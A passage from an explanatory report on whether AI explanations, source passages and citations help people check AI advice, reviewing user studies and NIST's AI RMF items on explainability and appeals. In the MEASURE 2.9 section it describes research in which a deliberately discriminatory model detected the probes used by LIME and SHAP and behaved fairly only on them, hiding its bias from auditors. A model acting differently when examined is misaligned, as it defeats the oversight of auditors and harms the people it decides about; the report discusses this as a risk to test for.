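In sepsis, that is often unclear. Treatment varies widely between doctors, and patients can do badly even after the best possible decisions. Fok and Weld count this study among the 21 with no complementary performance, but its main findings concern confidence and agreement, not accuracy. It is better evidence that explanations can raise confidence without producing consistent agreement than that they fail to improve treatment.

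### Heatmaps in a factory and a radiology test

The strongest evidence for giving professionals explanations comes from two experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one, 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory each inspected 200 product images for defects such as missing components. In the other, 113 US radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions.

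Everyone saw an AI's score from 0 to 100 for each image. Half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the score. The experiments therefore tested what an explanation adds to a score that already shows how certain the AI is. Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and accuracy on images without one.

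| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong advice | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| AI alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

With heatmaps, the factory workers followed more of the right advice and overruled more of the wrong advice, and they spent no longer on each image. A simple measure of how well they told the two apart is the share of right advice they followed minus the share of wrong advice they followed. It rose from 80 percentage points to about 96.

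For the radiologists, the same measure rose only from about 30 to 33. They followed more of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, which looks more like persuasion than checking. The extra acceptance was still useful. Both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, compared with 71.4% for the AI alone, but the balanced accuracy figures imply that the heatmaps raised the share of healthy X-rays they correctly cleared from about 68% to 77%.

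The difference may come from what each group could compare the heatmap with. The factory workers had a picture of a faultless product beside the image, so they could check in nearly one step whether a component was missing at the highlighted spot. A radiologist still has to judge whether a highlighted patch is a lesion.

This account fits Fok and Weld's theory, but like their table, it relies on classifying the explanations after the results were known. Their table lists similar heatmaps for image classification as unverifiable. If someone had classified the factory heatmaps the same way beforehand, the results would have counted against the theory.

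The experiments also had no group working without AI. On average, participants with heatmaps scored slightly higher than the AI alone, and 73.1% of the factory workers with heatmaps outscored it, but this does not establish complementary performance. The factory workers all came from a single shift at one factory, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other workplaces.

### When acceptance is enough

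An explanation that only persuades people can still improve decisions if the AI is better than they are. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 analysis describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks, each with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On two of the tasks, people compared with the AI as follows:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
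|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Accepting every answer would have gained people four points on the hotel reviews but lost them 17 on the birds. Even an uninformative explanation could therefore have helped on the reviews if it had persuaded people to accept every answer. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

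Fok and Weld accept that persuasion can be useful in high-risk work where regulations require a human to decide but the AI is more accurate. In such work, an organisation may be satisfied if its staff do as well as the AI alone, and explanations can help because they tend to make people accept the AI's advice. But the organisation then depends on the AI staying more accurate than its staff. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the standard model improved clinicians' diagnoses, while the biased model made them much worse, and clinicians could not reliably tell from the explanations which model they were using.

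Explanations might also have benefits that appear only after many decisions. Besides learning what a model can do, people might notice patterns in the task that they had missed, as Fok and Weld suggest. For example, a factory worker might learn from the heatmaps that one connector is often loose, and then check it even when the AI gives the product a good score.

The meta-analyses can't show whether this happens. *AutoAnalysis* combined results on how people performed with AI, and notes that these do not establish how AI affects learning or whether people keep their skills. An experiment on learning would have to follow people for weeks and then test them without the AI. If those who had seen explanations did better than those who had seen only answers, the explanations would have taught them something, even if both groups had performed equally well with the AI.

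## Do a language model's written reasons or source passages help users check its answers?

Language models usually give reasons with their answers, and many chatbots add links to sources. Suppose a loan officer asks a model whether an applicant missed any payments last year. It answers, "Yes, the bank returned two payments in March because the account was overdrawn." The details make the reason seem copied from the file. But the model produced both the answer and the reason, so if it mixed up two applicants' statements, both will contain the same mistake and agree with each other.

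Training may add to the problem. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that people tend to favour longer, more detailed explanations, and that developers often fine-tune models on human preferences. This would push models towards rationales that readers like, whether or not they help readers find mistakes.

The officer can check the answer against a page of the bank statement because the model didn't write that page. This works only if the page is genuine (it comes from this applicant's statement), relevant (it covers the payments in question) and complete (no later page shows that the bank made an error and reversed it).

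### Whole document, passages or written explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, compared the two types of support directly. Their 162 participants, recruited online in the US, checked facts that a language model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. For each article, participants marked five table entries as correct or incorrect: the study's location, the digital technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

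The model was GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. It got all 15 entries right, so the researchers had it write a plausible wrong version of each. In one table, for example, the correct entry for technology was motion-activated cameras and the wrong one was drones with thermal cameras. On average, 30% of the entries that participants saw were wrong.

Each group of 54 people had one form of support:

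- **Article:** the whole text as a PDF, which participants could search.
- **Passages:** the three paragraphs of the article that best matched the words of the entry, according to BM25, a standard search-engine method for ranking text.
- **Written explanation:** a rationale from GPT-OSS-20B, which the researchers had asked to justify the entry. For some wrong entries it explained why the entry was wrong instead, and the researchers left these explanations in. They told participants that a different AI had done the checking.

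| | Article | Passages | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Trust in the AI that filled in the table (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the support itself (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Right entries accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
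| Wrong entries caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The passages reduced the time people took by 28% and the written explanation reduced it by 45%. People also found the task less demanding with either one. About 70% of the entries were right, so a perfect checker would have accepted about 70%. People accepted significantly more than that with the written explanation and significantly fewer with the passages.

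The last two rows of the table are estimates from the published averages. If *a* is the share of right entries that people accepted and *d* the share of wrong ones they caught, then:

entries accepted = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − d)

overall accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3d

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.3(1 − 2*d*). For the written explanation, the difference is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so *d* is about 0.41. On this estimate, people with the written explanation missed nearly three in five errors, while people with the passages missed about one in five. Irons and colleagues also found that the written-explanation group was significantly worse at catching errors than either of the other groups.

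Overall accuracy hid this, because it did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .08). People with the written explanation made up for most of the errors they missed by rejecting almost no right entries. How much this matters depends on the work. Suppose a company checks 1,000 entries, 50 of them wrong, and its staff behave as the participants did:

| | Errors missed | Right entries rejected |
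|---|---|---|
| Article | 13 | 87 |
| Passages | 10 | 151 |
| Written explanation | 30 | 18 |

The written explanation would give the highest accuracy here, about 95%, but accepting all 1,000 entries without reading them would also give about 95%. The passages would leave the fewest errors in the data, though somebody would have to recheck 151 good entries.

People probably rejected good entries because three paragraphs did not always contain everything they needed. Irons and colleagues speculate that people who cannot fully confirm an entry prefer to reject it, and their exploratory analysis is consistent with this. For the two short entries, location and technology, the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy. For the three longer ones, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with the written explanation. They were also more accurate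 than people with the passages, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .08).

One of the longer entries shows why. An article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, reported that feeding the bird's predators cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The wrong version gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. To check either version, a reader has to find two results, which may be in different paragraphs.

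People who saw the written explanation trusted the AI that had filled in the table more than the others did, although they did not trust the explanation itself more than the others trusted the article or the passages. People who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its entries (r = .57). Researchers who asked only about trust in the explanation would have missed its effect on trust in the AI.

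The researchers discarded a participant's answers on an article if the person had hardly opened the support for it, so the results show what happens when people look at the support, but not how often they would choose to. The researchers also introduced the errors deliberately, and a model's own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. People with the written explanation could not open the article, so the experiment tested the explanation as a replacement for the source.

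### Explanations beside the evidence

Written explanations seem to do less harm when the source is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants to judge an AI fact-checker built on Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open language model. The experiment is also a chapter of the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

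Each participant saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, with the AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to read two short extracts of evidence on the same screen. For each claim, they chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which described where the evidence agreed or conflicted. The third group saw only the verdict and certainty restated as a sentence.

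| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | Verdict and certainty restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Said they used the evidence | 71.0% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Said they used the explanation | 61.4% | 59.5% | 34.4% |
| Followed right verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Followed wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |

The first row is the share of participants, and the next two are shares of decisions. Overall, people based their decisions on the evidence more often than on the explanation, the verdict (41.1%), the certainty score (31.0%) or their own knowledge (20.3%). People with a real explanation opened less of the evidence, but they did not follow significantly more wrong verdicts.

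These explanations quoted the evidence, which made them easier to check. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as went into building it. The explanation for the AI's "false" verdict was that the claim came from a shortened quotation. It included the missing part, according to which a windmill at a good site produces that much energy in three years or less. Readers could look for those words in the first extract. Some participants reported finding flaws in the AI's logic this way. Some readers liked the explanations of uncertainty less because they found them contradictory and confusing.

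People also followed the AI more often when its certainty was above 50% (62.6% of the time) than below (46.5%). That was a mistake in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen claims so that the AI was right equally often at both levels.

Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. The experiment only partly supports this because every group had the evidence, so it doesn't show how people would have reacted to the same explanations without it. According to the thesis, people agreed with the AI on 50% of claims when they used the evidence and 64% when they did not. But they chose when to use it, and some wrote that they checked because they already distrusted the AI, so the lower agreement may partly reflect doubts they had before checking.

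In the first trial sessions, participants had unlimited time to decide whether each claim was true. The first three people often just read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit so that people would pay attention to the AI's verdict and explanation. People may not need the AI's reasons at all when they have only two short extracts to read and plenty of time.

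### An older result with longer passages

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results for explanations shown alongside evidence. Eighty online workers each checked 20 claims, half true and half false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool anyone who checked them. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, which is now many generations old. It was given ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

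The workers were in five groups of 16. One group had no help, one read the ten paragraphs, one read ChatGPT's explanation, one read its arguments for both sides, and one read both the paragraphs and the explanation.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
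| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The study used the paragraphs in place of a search engine, so nobody searched the live web. People took 2.5 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.0 minute with the explanation, and their overall accuracy was nearly the same (73% and 74%). But people with the explanation were less accurate than ChatGPT alone (78%), and when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people with no help.

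Arguments for both sides fixed much of the overreliance, but they left readers without a single answer to follow, and ChatGPT could argue convincingly for the wrong side. For example, one false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in all-time wins. In its argument for the claim, ChatGPT repeated "third" as if it came from Wikipedia, and in its argument against, it gave the correct rank, fifth. A reader with only the two arguments had no way to tell which rank was correct. Weighted by ChatGPT's 78% accuracy, the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of about 69% for readers shown both arguments, lower than with the one-sided explanation.

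People who had both the paragraphs and the explanation were right on only 43% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 54% for people who had the paragraphs alone. Those with both spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the paragraphs. Groups of 16 are too small to show whether the explanation undid some of the paragraphs' benefit. If it did, length may be one reason why Warren and colleagues' participants coped better. Their extracts were each a few sentences at most, while the ten paragraphs for each claim averaged 188 words, or nearly 1,900 words in total.

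The paragraphs also lacked at least one sentence that a reader needed for 18.5% of claims. ChatGPT was right on 67.6% of those claims, compared with 80.4% when the evidence was complete, and people were less accurate on them too, whatever kind of help they had. A poor search therefore made ChatGPT's answers less accurate and left readers with less evidence to check them.

### Links and contradictions

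Most chatbots link to their sources instead of showing the source text. Kim and colleagues tested such links in August 2024 with 308 US participants, who saw answers from "Theta", an imaginary language model. The yes-or-no questions were ones that most people got wrong in a pilot test, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, wrote the explanations, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, supplied the links. Each person saw eight responses, half of them wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without three links.

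| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as a useful check should. But the improvement started from a low base. Overall accuracy, calculated here as the average over right and wrong answers, was barely above the 50% expected from chance. Links also made people more confident in their decisions when Theta was wrong (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 for the answer alone).

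Participants opened a link for only 22% to 28% of the responses that included links, but those clicks could account for the ten-point fall in wrong answers accepted. If people who didn't click behaved as if there were no links, those who did would have had to accept about 42% of wrong answers instead of 78%. That is possible because the links were real and relevant and mostly led to accurate pages, even when Theta's answer was wrong, so anyone who opened one had a good chance of finding the mistake. Links may also have made people think harder without clicking, a possibility that both Kim and colleagues and Warren and colleagues allow for in their discussions.

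Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes", then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or missing. In Si and colleagues' experiment, contradictions were the most common reason (40.7%) that people who saw only an explanation gave for correctly overruling ChatGPT.

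Checking for a contradiction takes little effort, since everything the reader needs is in the explanation. But only three of Kim and colleagues' 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, and the researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been unusual in other ways. Readers will also see fewer of these warning signs if a model writes more consistently, even if its answers are no better.

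### Do people open citations?

People seem to check even less outside experiments on error-catching. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, a 2026 user study of several chatbots, found that people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every platform. ChatGPT users were the most active, hovering about 22% of the time and clicking about 12%. Users were still satisfied, even with Qwen, whose references were less accurate. A company that relied on satisfaction scores would therefore not learn that its citations were poor.

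Data from search engines are harder to interpret. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) quotes a finding that Google users are less likely to click a link when the page has an AI summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) cites earlier research in which other summaries and snippets also reduced clicks. But a fall in clicks doesn't show that people check less than they used to. In an ordinary search, people click mainly to get the answer. Once a summary has given it, they click only if they want to check it or read more.

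In Warren and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, 64% of participants opened both extracts for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. This was probably because the evidence was short and on the same screen, and because the task was to judge an AI. Higher stakes alone are probably not enough to make people check, since in an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked about 7% of the time even on health questions.

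### How often do citations support the answer?

Opening a citation helps only if the source supports the sentence it accompanies. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) quotes a 2023 audit of four AI search engines by Liu and colleagues, in which 74.5% of citations supported their sentence and only 51.5% of sentences had full support. These figures are out of date because the products have changed a great deal, but even a low error rate per citation can affect many answers. If 95% of citations were good and the errors were independent, an answer with ten citations would contain at least one bad one about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

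A reader who opens one citation and finds that it supports its sentence has checked only that sentence. If the citation doesn't support the sentence, the answer may still be right, because the model may have attached the wrong page to a true statement.

*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* also distinguishes the sources an AI lists from those whose content it uses. Someone checking a single answer can use either kind if it settles the question, as the encyclopedia entry on Einstein did.

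### Displayed reasoning steps

Some systems also show their reasoning as a series of steps, which researchers call "chain-of-thought" when the model writes them before its answer. None of the experiments above measured how chain-of-thought affects reliance, but the distinction between assertion and evidence also applies to each step.

One question in Kim and colleagues' preliminary study with 16 people was how many grains of rice go on the last square of a Go board if the first square holds one grain and each following square holds twice as many as the one before. A model might reason that the board has 19 × 19 = 361 squares, so the amount doubles 360 times, which gives 2³⁶⁰ grains. A reader can check every step except the size of the board without outside help. If the model had confused Go with chess and written "64 squares", anyone who knew Go would see where it went wrong.

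A factual claim such as "Brazil has 213 million people", however, is no easier to check as a step in a list than in a paragraph. The reader can test whether the conclusion follows from the steps, but still needs a source for each fact. A long series of steps might therefore look thorough while leaving the reader with most of the checking to do.

The steps also may not reflect how the model produced the answer. That matters little to a reader who can check each step, but more to one who wants to know whether the model ignored something, such as a document in the loan file, because the steps may not show the omission.

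### When is a citation a one-step check?

A citation gives a one-step check only under fairly narrow conditions:

| | One-step check | Only looks like one |
|---|---|---|
| Where the link leads | To the words that matter, already marked | To the front page of a 40-page document |
| What the source contains | The claim itself | Material on the same topic |
| The surrounding text | Doesn't change the meaning | Contains an exception or a later correction |
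| What the answer contains | One fact | A list or summary drawn from several places |
| Who wrote the source | Someone the reader can identify and has reason to trust | An unnamed author, or another AI |

Warren and colleagues removed the names of their sources so that familiar ones would not sway participants, and told participants to assume that the evidence was reasonably reliable, but many still complained. Some tried to guess the source from the writing style, or found a text more credible because it contained statistics, even though statistics can be invented.

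Claims about totals and absences are especially hard to check, because a single passage may not settle them. One false claim in Si and colleagues' experiment was that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. ChatGPT correctly explained that the evidence did not support the claim. A participant who had both this explanation and the paragraphs found a couple of tours in the paragraphs and nothing about eleven, but judged the claim true.

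The loan officer has the same difficulty. One page of one statement can confirm the model's answer that the applicant missed a payment. But if the answer is that the applicant missed none, the officer has to look through all twelve months, because a link to one page with no missed payment proves very little.

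## What does NIST ask about explainability, and why is user feedback a separate item?

A loan applicant usually knows whether she missed any payments, even if a loan officer would need a long time to confirm it. If the AI gets this wrong, she can correct the mistake only if the bank gives her a way to object. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, treats explanations and objections separately in its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF).

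### How the framework works

NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as a voluntary aid for organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI. It has four parts, called functions:

- Govern: set policies, assign responsibilities and get staff to take AI risks seriously
- Map: establish what the system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong
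- Measure: test the system and track its risks
- Manage: decide what to do about those risks, and do it.

Each function is divided into numbered categories, and each category into numbered subcategories. There are 72 subcategories in all. MEASURE 2.9 is the ninth subcategory in the second category of the Measure function. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists the subcategories, describes each one as an outcome for the organisation to reach, without prescribing a method.

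NIST covers methods in the Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions for every subcategory. NIST calls it "neither a checklist nor set of steps" and says organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. They can also choose among the framework's outcomes.

Some common claims about the framework are therefore misleading. A vendor who says that NIST "requires" decision trees is wrong, because the framework is voluntary and decision trees appear only among the Playbook's suggestions. A bank can truthfully say it uses the AI RMF after adopting only a handful of subcategories, which may not include the ones on explanations or appeals.

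### "What", "how" and "why"

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), another chapter of the framework, separates three ideas that people often run together. The loan examples here are illustrations, not NIST's own:

| Term | Question | Meaning | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "What happened" | How much information about the system and its output is available to people who deal with it | A model scored the application on 3 March, and an officer made the final decision |
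| Explainability | "How" | A representation of the mechanisms behind the system's operation | The model combines the results of 500 decision trees trained on past loans |
| Interpretability | "Why" | What the output means, given the system's purpose | "Likely to default" means a predicted risk above 20%, mainly because of a missing credit history |

Many researchers use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. In NIST's vocabulary, a chart or rationale that gives reasons for one recommendation mainly serves interpretability.

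The three questions don't cover whether a recommendation is right, which a source passage or a highlighted path through a maze can help a user decide. NIST covers correctness under another characteristic, "valid and reliable", but that concerns how the system performs across many cases. Neither the three questions nor that characteristic gives much direct help to an officer who wants to verify one answer.

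NIST also says this part of the framework assumes that people perceive risk because they can't make sense of the output or put it in context. This describes underreliance quite well, since a confused officer may reject good advice, but not overreliance, where the user perceives too little risk. For example, the clinicians whom the biased model misled in Jabbour and colleagues' study should have been more suspicious of it. NIST expects transparency to increase confidence in a system, but adds that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate.

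### The four principles

For more detail, the framework refers readers to an earlier NIST report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8312), by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021). The principles are:

- Explanation: the system gives evidence or reasons for its output or its process.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
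- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy, which other researchers call faithfulness, from the accuracy of the decision. Explanation accuracy can conflict with the second principle, because a complete description of a large model is too long for most people to use.

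The knowledge limits principle differs from the other three because it concerns when a system should not answer. Suppose a bank trained its model on people with monthly salaries, and a self-employed fisherman applies. Under this principle, the system would decline to score him, and the officer would know to decide the case without a score. This works only if the software can detect unfamiliar cases. If it gives the fisherman a wrong score with high confidence, the officer gets no warning.

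In the AI RMF, NIST addresses a system's knowledge limits in two items that an organisation would miss if it read only MEASURE 2.9, the item on explanations. Under MAP 2.2, NIST asks organisations to document these limits and how people will use and oversee the system's output. Under MEASURE 2.6, the system should be able to fail safely if someone uses it beyond its knowledge limits.

### MEASURE 2.9: explaining the model and its output

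The outcome has two parts. The first is that the AI model "is explained, validated, and documented", and the second is that the system's output "is interpreted within its context", as the organisation recorded it under the Map function. Both are meant "to inform responsible use and governance".

Explaining the model is therefore only part of the item. The item also covers validation, which means obtaining objective evidence that the model meets the requirements of its intended use. The second half of the item, on interpreting output in context, matters because the same output can mean different things in different settings. An 81% risk of default from a model built for car loans may mean very little when a bank uses the model for mortgages, however well the bank explains it.

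NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook's page on this function, lists several groups that benefit from explainability, including the people who operate, oversee and use the system. It also says that explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor and audit. A company could do much of this work in technical documents that loan officers never read.

NIST's suggested actions include producing explainable models, after-the-fact explanations and audit logs. Where possible, it prefers models that people can understand directly, such as decision trees and rule-based models. An officer can follow a small decision tree question by question to its recommendation, so there is no doubt that the explanation matches the model. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST accepts that interpretability may reduce predictive accuracy somewhat. It leaves that choice to the organisation because the answer depends on the values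 at stake.

Other suggestions are about testing the explanations themselves, since they "may not accurately summarize complex systems". NIST lists properties to test without defining them or setting a pass mark. In ordinary technical use, the main ones mean roughly this:

- fidelity: how closely the explanation matches the model's behaviour, either around one case ("local") or across all cases ("global")
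- consistency: whether the same application gets the same explanation each time
- robustness: whether the explanation survives trivial changes, such as rounding an income to the nearest $10
- resilience to manipulation: whether someone could make the explanation hide what the model is doing.

The last of these is a real danger. The Playbook's reading list for this item includes *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), in which Slack, Hilgard and colleagues attacked two popular methods for estimating feature importance. Both methods alter a case repeatedly and record how the output changes, but many of the altered cases don't resemble any real person. The researchers built a model that discriminated against real people but recognised the artificial cases and gave unbiased outputs on them, so the explanations pointed to harmless inputs.

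These tests don't show whether the model is right. A simple rule that matches the model on every application in a test has perfect fidelity, but it repeats all the model's mistakes. An auditor can use the rule to learn how the model behaves, but it doesn't help an officer tell which of the model's answers to reject.

NIST also suggests that organisations test explanations before deployment by asking end users, and people whom the system might affect, whether the explanations are "accurate, clear, and understandable". Officers can easily judge whether a chart is clear, but they are badly placed to judge its accuracy because they can't see how the model works. User trials therefore don't replace the technical tests, and neither shows that the explanations improve decisions.

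The remaining suggestions are mostly about record-keeping and maintenance. They include documenting the training data and decision thresholds, reporting error rates for different demographic groups, and testing whether the model has changed over time.

### MEASURE 3.3: problems and appeals

Under this outcome, both end users, such as the loan officer, and "impacted communities", such as applicants, can report problems and "appeal system outcomes". The organisation uses what it learns in its evaluation metrics.

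A report points out a problem with the system, while an appeal asks for a different decision. For example, an officer who notices that the software keeps confusing two branches of the same employer can report the fault without asking the bank to reopen any loan. To meet the third part of the outcome, the organisation also has to use the reports and appeals it collects when it evaluates the system.

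According to NIST, the people who build and run AI systems often can't see the effects, so they need to hear about them directly from users and from those affected. Its suggested actions are to:

- measure how well the error-reporting process works
- analyse the types of appeal, how often people make them and how they end
- measure how many people take part, and how many know that they can
- use the feedback to check whether the organisation is measuring the right things.

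What the number of appeals means depends heavily on how many people know they can appeal. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants after AI advice, and 40 of them appeal. If a survey shows that only 200 of the 1,000 knew they could appeal, then one in five of those who knew did so, and a manager couldn't safely conclude that the other 96% of applicants accepted the decision.

The bank also can't assume that the 40% overturn rate on appeals applies to all its refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. It does know that reviewers disagreed with at least 16 refusals, or 1.6% of the total.

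Appeals also reveal only wrong rejections, since people who get a loan don't appeal. Wrong approvals show up later as defaults. If the bank added successful appeals to its metrics but ignored repayments, the model would look too strict even if it was also approving too many bad loans.

### Why are there two items?

NIST doesn't explain why it separates explainability from user feedback, but where they appear in the framework suggests a reason. MEASURE 2.9, on explainability, is in the category for evaluating a system's trustworthy characteristics, along with safety, privacy and fairness. MEASURE 3.3, on user feedback, is in the category for tracking risks over time. Organisations use the first to examine a property of the system and its output, and the second to find out what happened when people used it.

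Two imaginary banks show that an organisation can satisfy either item without the other. The first uses a small decision tree. It has validated and documented the model, tested the explanations and tried them on its officers. The tree treats winter months without wages as unemployment, so it marks down seasonal workers. Its explanation, "gaps in employment", is faithful and easy to understand. But refused applicants have no way to appeal, so the bank never hears that many of these people earn a steady income over the year.

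The second bank buys a model that nobody on its staff can explain. But any refused applicant can have another officer decide the case afresh, and the bank counts the reversals when it evaluates the model. It soon notices that seasonal workers win most of their appeals. The bank then knows where the model fails, but not which input causes the errors or whether a fix would create new mistakes elsewhere.

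Some mistakes also can't be detected from inside the system. If the bank wrongly returned two of an applicant's payments, the model may process the record as intended and give a faithful explanation. The error is in the record, and the applicant may be the only person who knows about it.

One risk of treating explainability and user feedback as separate items is that separate departments will handle them. Data scientists would test the explanations while customer service answered the complaints, and neither would learn from the other. NIST partly guards against this by noting, in the Playbook's commentary on MEASURE 2.8, that processes for seeking redress usually depend on the explainability work under MEASURE 2.9. For example, a loan applicant who is told only that the bank refused her has little to contest, but if the letter mentions two returned payments in March, she can send proof that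 the bank was at fault. The explanation can therefore be valuable to her even if it didn't make the loan officer's decisions more accurate.

### Where NIST joins them

Several other items connect explanations with feedback. The middle column of this table paraphrases the framework's outcomes, and the right-hand column gives some of the Playbook's optional suggestions:

| Item | Outcome in the AI RMF | Suggestions in the Playbook |
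|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.8 | The organisation examines and documents risks associated with transparency and accountability | Test explanations with operators, users, decision-makers and the people they decide about; keep statistics on overrides, complaints and response times |
| MEASURE 2.9 | The organisation explains, validates and documents the model, and interprets its output in context | Test explanations for fidelity and consistency; try them on users before deployment |
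| MEASURE 3.3 | People can report problems and appeal outcomes, and evaluation metrics take account of this | Analyse appeals and their results; measure awareness and participation |
| MEASURE 4.2 | Domain experts and others help to establish whether the system performs consistently as intended | Ask whether users find the output valid, explainable and interpretable; identify ways to confirm it; count overrides |
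| MANAGE 4.1 | The organisation carries out a monitoring plan after deployment, with provision for user input, appeals and overrides | Set up regular communication with users and others; respond to reported problems; retire systems that are too risky |

One complaint could involve most of these items. The applicant sees the two returned payments in her refusal letter and appeals, and a reviewer reverses the decision (MEASURE 3.3). The bank adds the reversal and the time it took to its statistics (MEASURE 2.8). Support staff try to trace the cause and, as suggested under MEASURE 3.1, note whether the explanation gave them enough information to do so. If similar reports arrive from other branches, the bank has evidence that the system is not performing as intended (MEASURE 4.2). It can then correct the payment records and monitor whether the errors stop (MANAGE 4.1).

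The override counts in MEASURE 2.8 and 4.2 don't show on their own whether an explanation improved decisions. In the 200-case example at the start, users overrode the AI equally often with the answer alone and with an explanation they could check, but they made much better decisions with the explanation. An organisation therefore also needs to know which recommendations people overrode.

The most relevant suggestion for a user who wants to verify an answer is probably the one under MEASURE 4.2 to identify mechanisms that "confirm/support AI system output". A link to the right page of a bank statement seems to qualify. But NIST gives no examples, and the suggestion is in a list about gathering feedback, where a designer working on explanations might never look.

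The MANAGE 4.1 outcome mentions appeals and overrides, but NIST suggests no appeal procedure there. An organisation therefore has to decide who reviews a case, how quickly, and whether the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation first. The post-deployment tests NIST suggests cover validity and reliability, bias and fairness, privacy, and security and resilience, but not explainability. Its more general suggestion to monitor risks associated with the trustworthiness characteristics would include explainability. In the Playbook's questions for MEASURE 2.9, NIST also asks how often the organisation should check that a system is still explainable.

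### What the Generative AI Profile adds

The Playbook's list of understandable models suits a loan-scoring system better than a chatbot. In July 2024, NIST published a companion to the framework, the *Generative AI Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), which covers systems that generate text, images and other content. It repeats many of the framework's outcomes and suggests further actions for each.

Under MEASURE 2.9, NIST suggests two actions. The first is to apply technical methods for explaining a model and document the results. A developer might use counterfactual prompts, which change one detail of a request to see whether the answer changes. For example, if deleting the returned payments from a loan file makes no difference to the recommendation, they probably weren't the reason for it, even if the written rationale cites them. The second is to document the model in detail, including any training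 on human feedback and any system that retrieves documents for it. Both actions mainly serve developers and auditors, and neither deals with how a chatbot's written reasons affect the person reading them.

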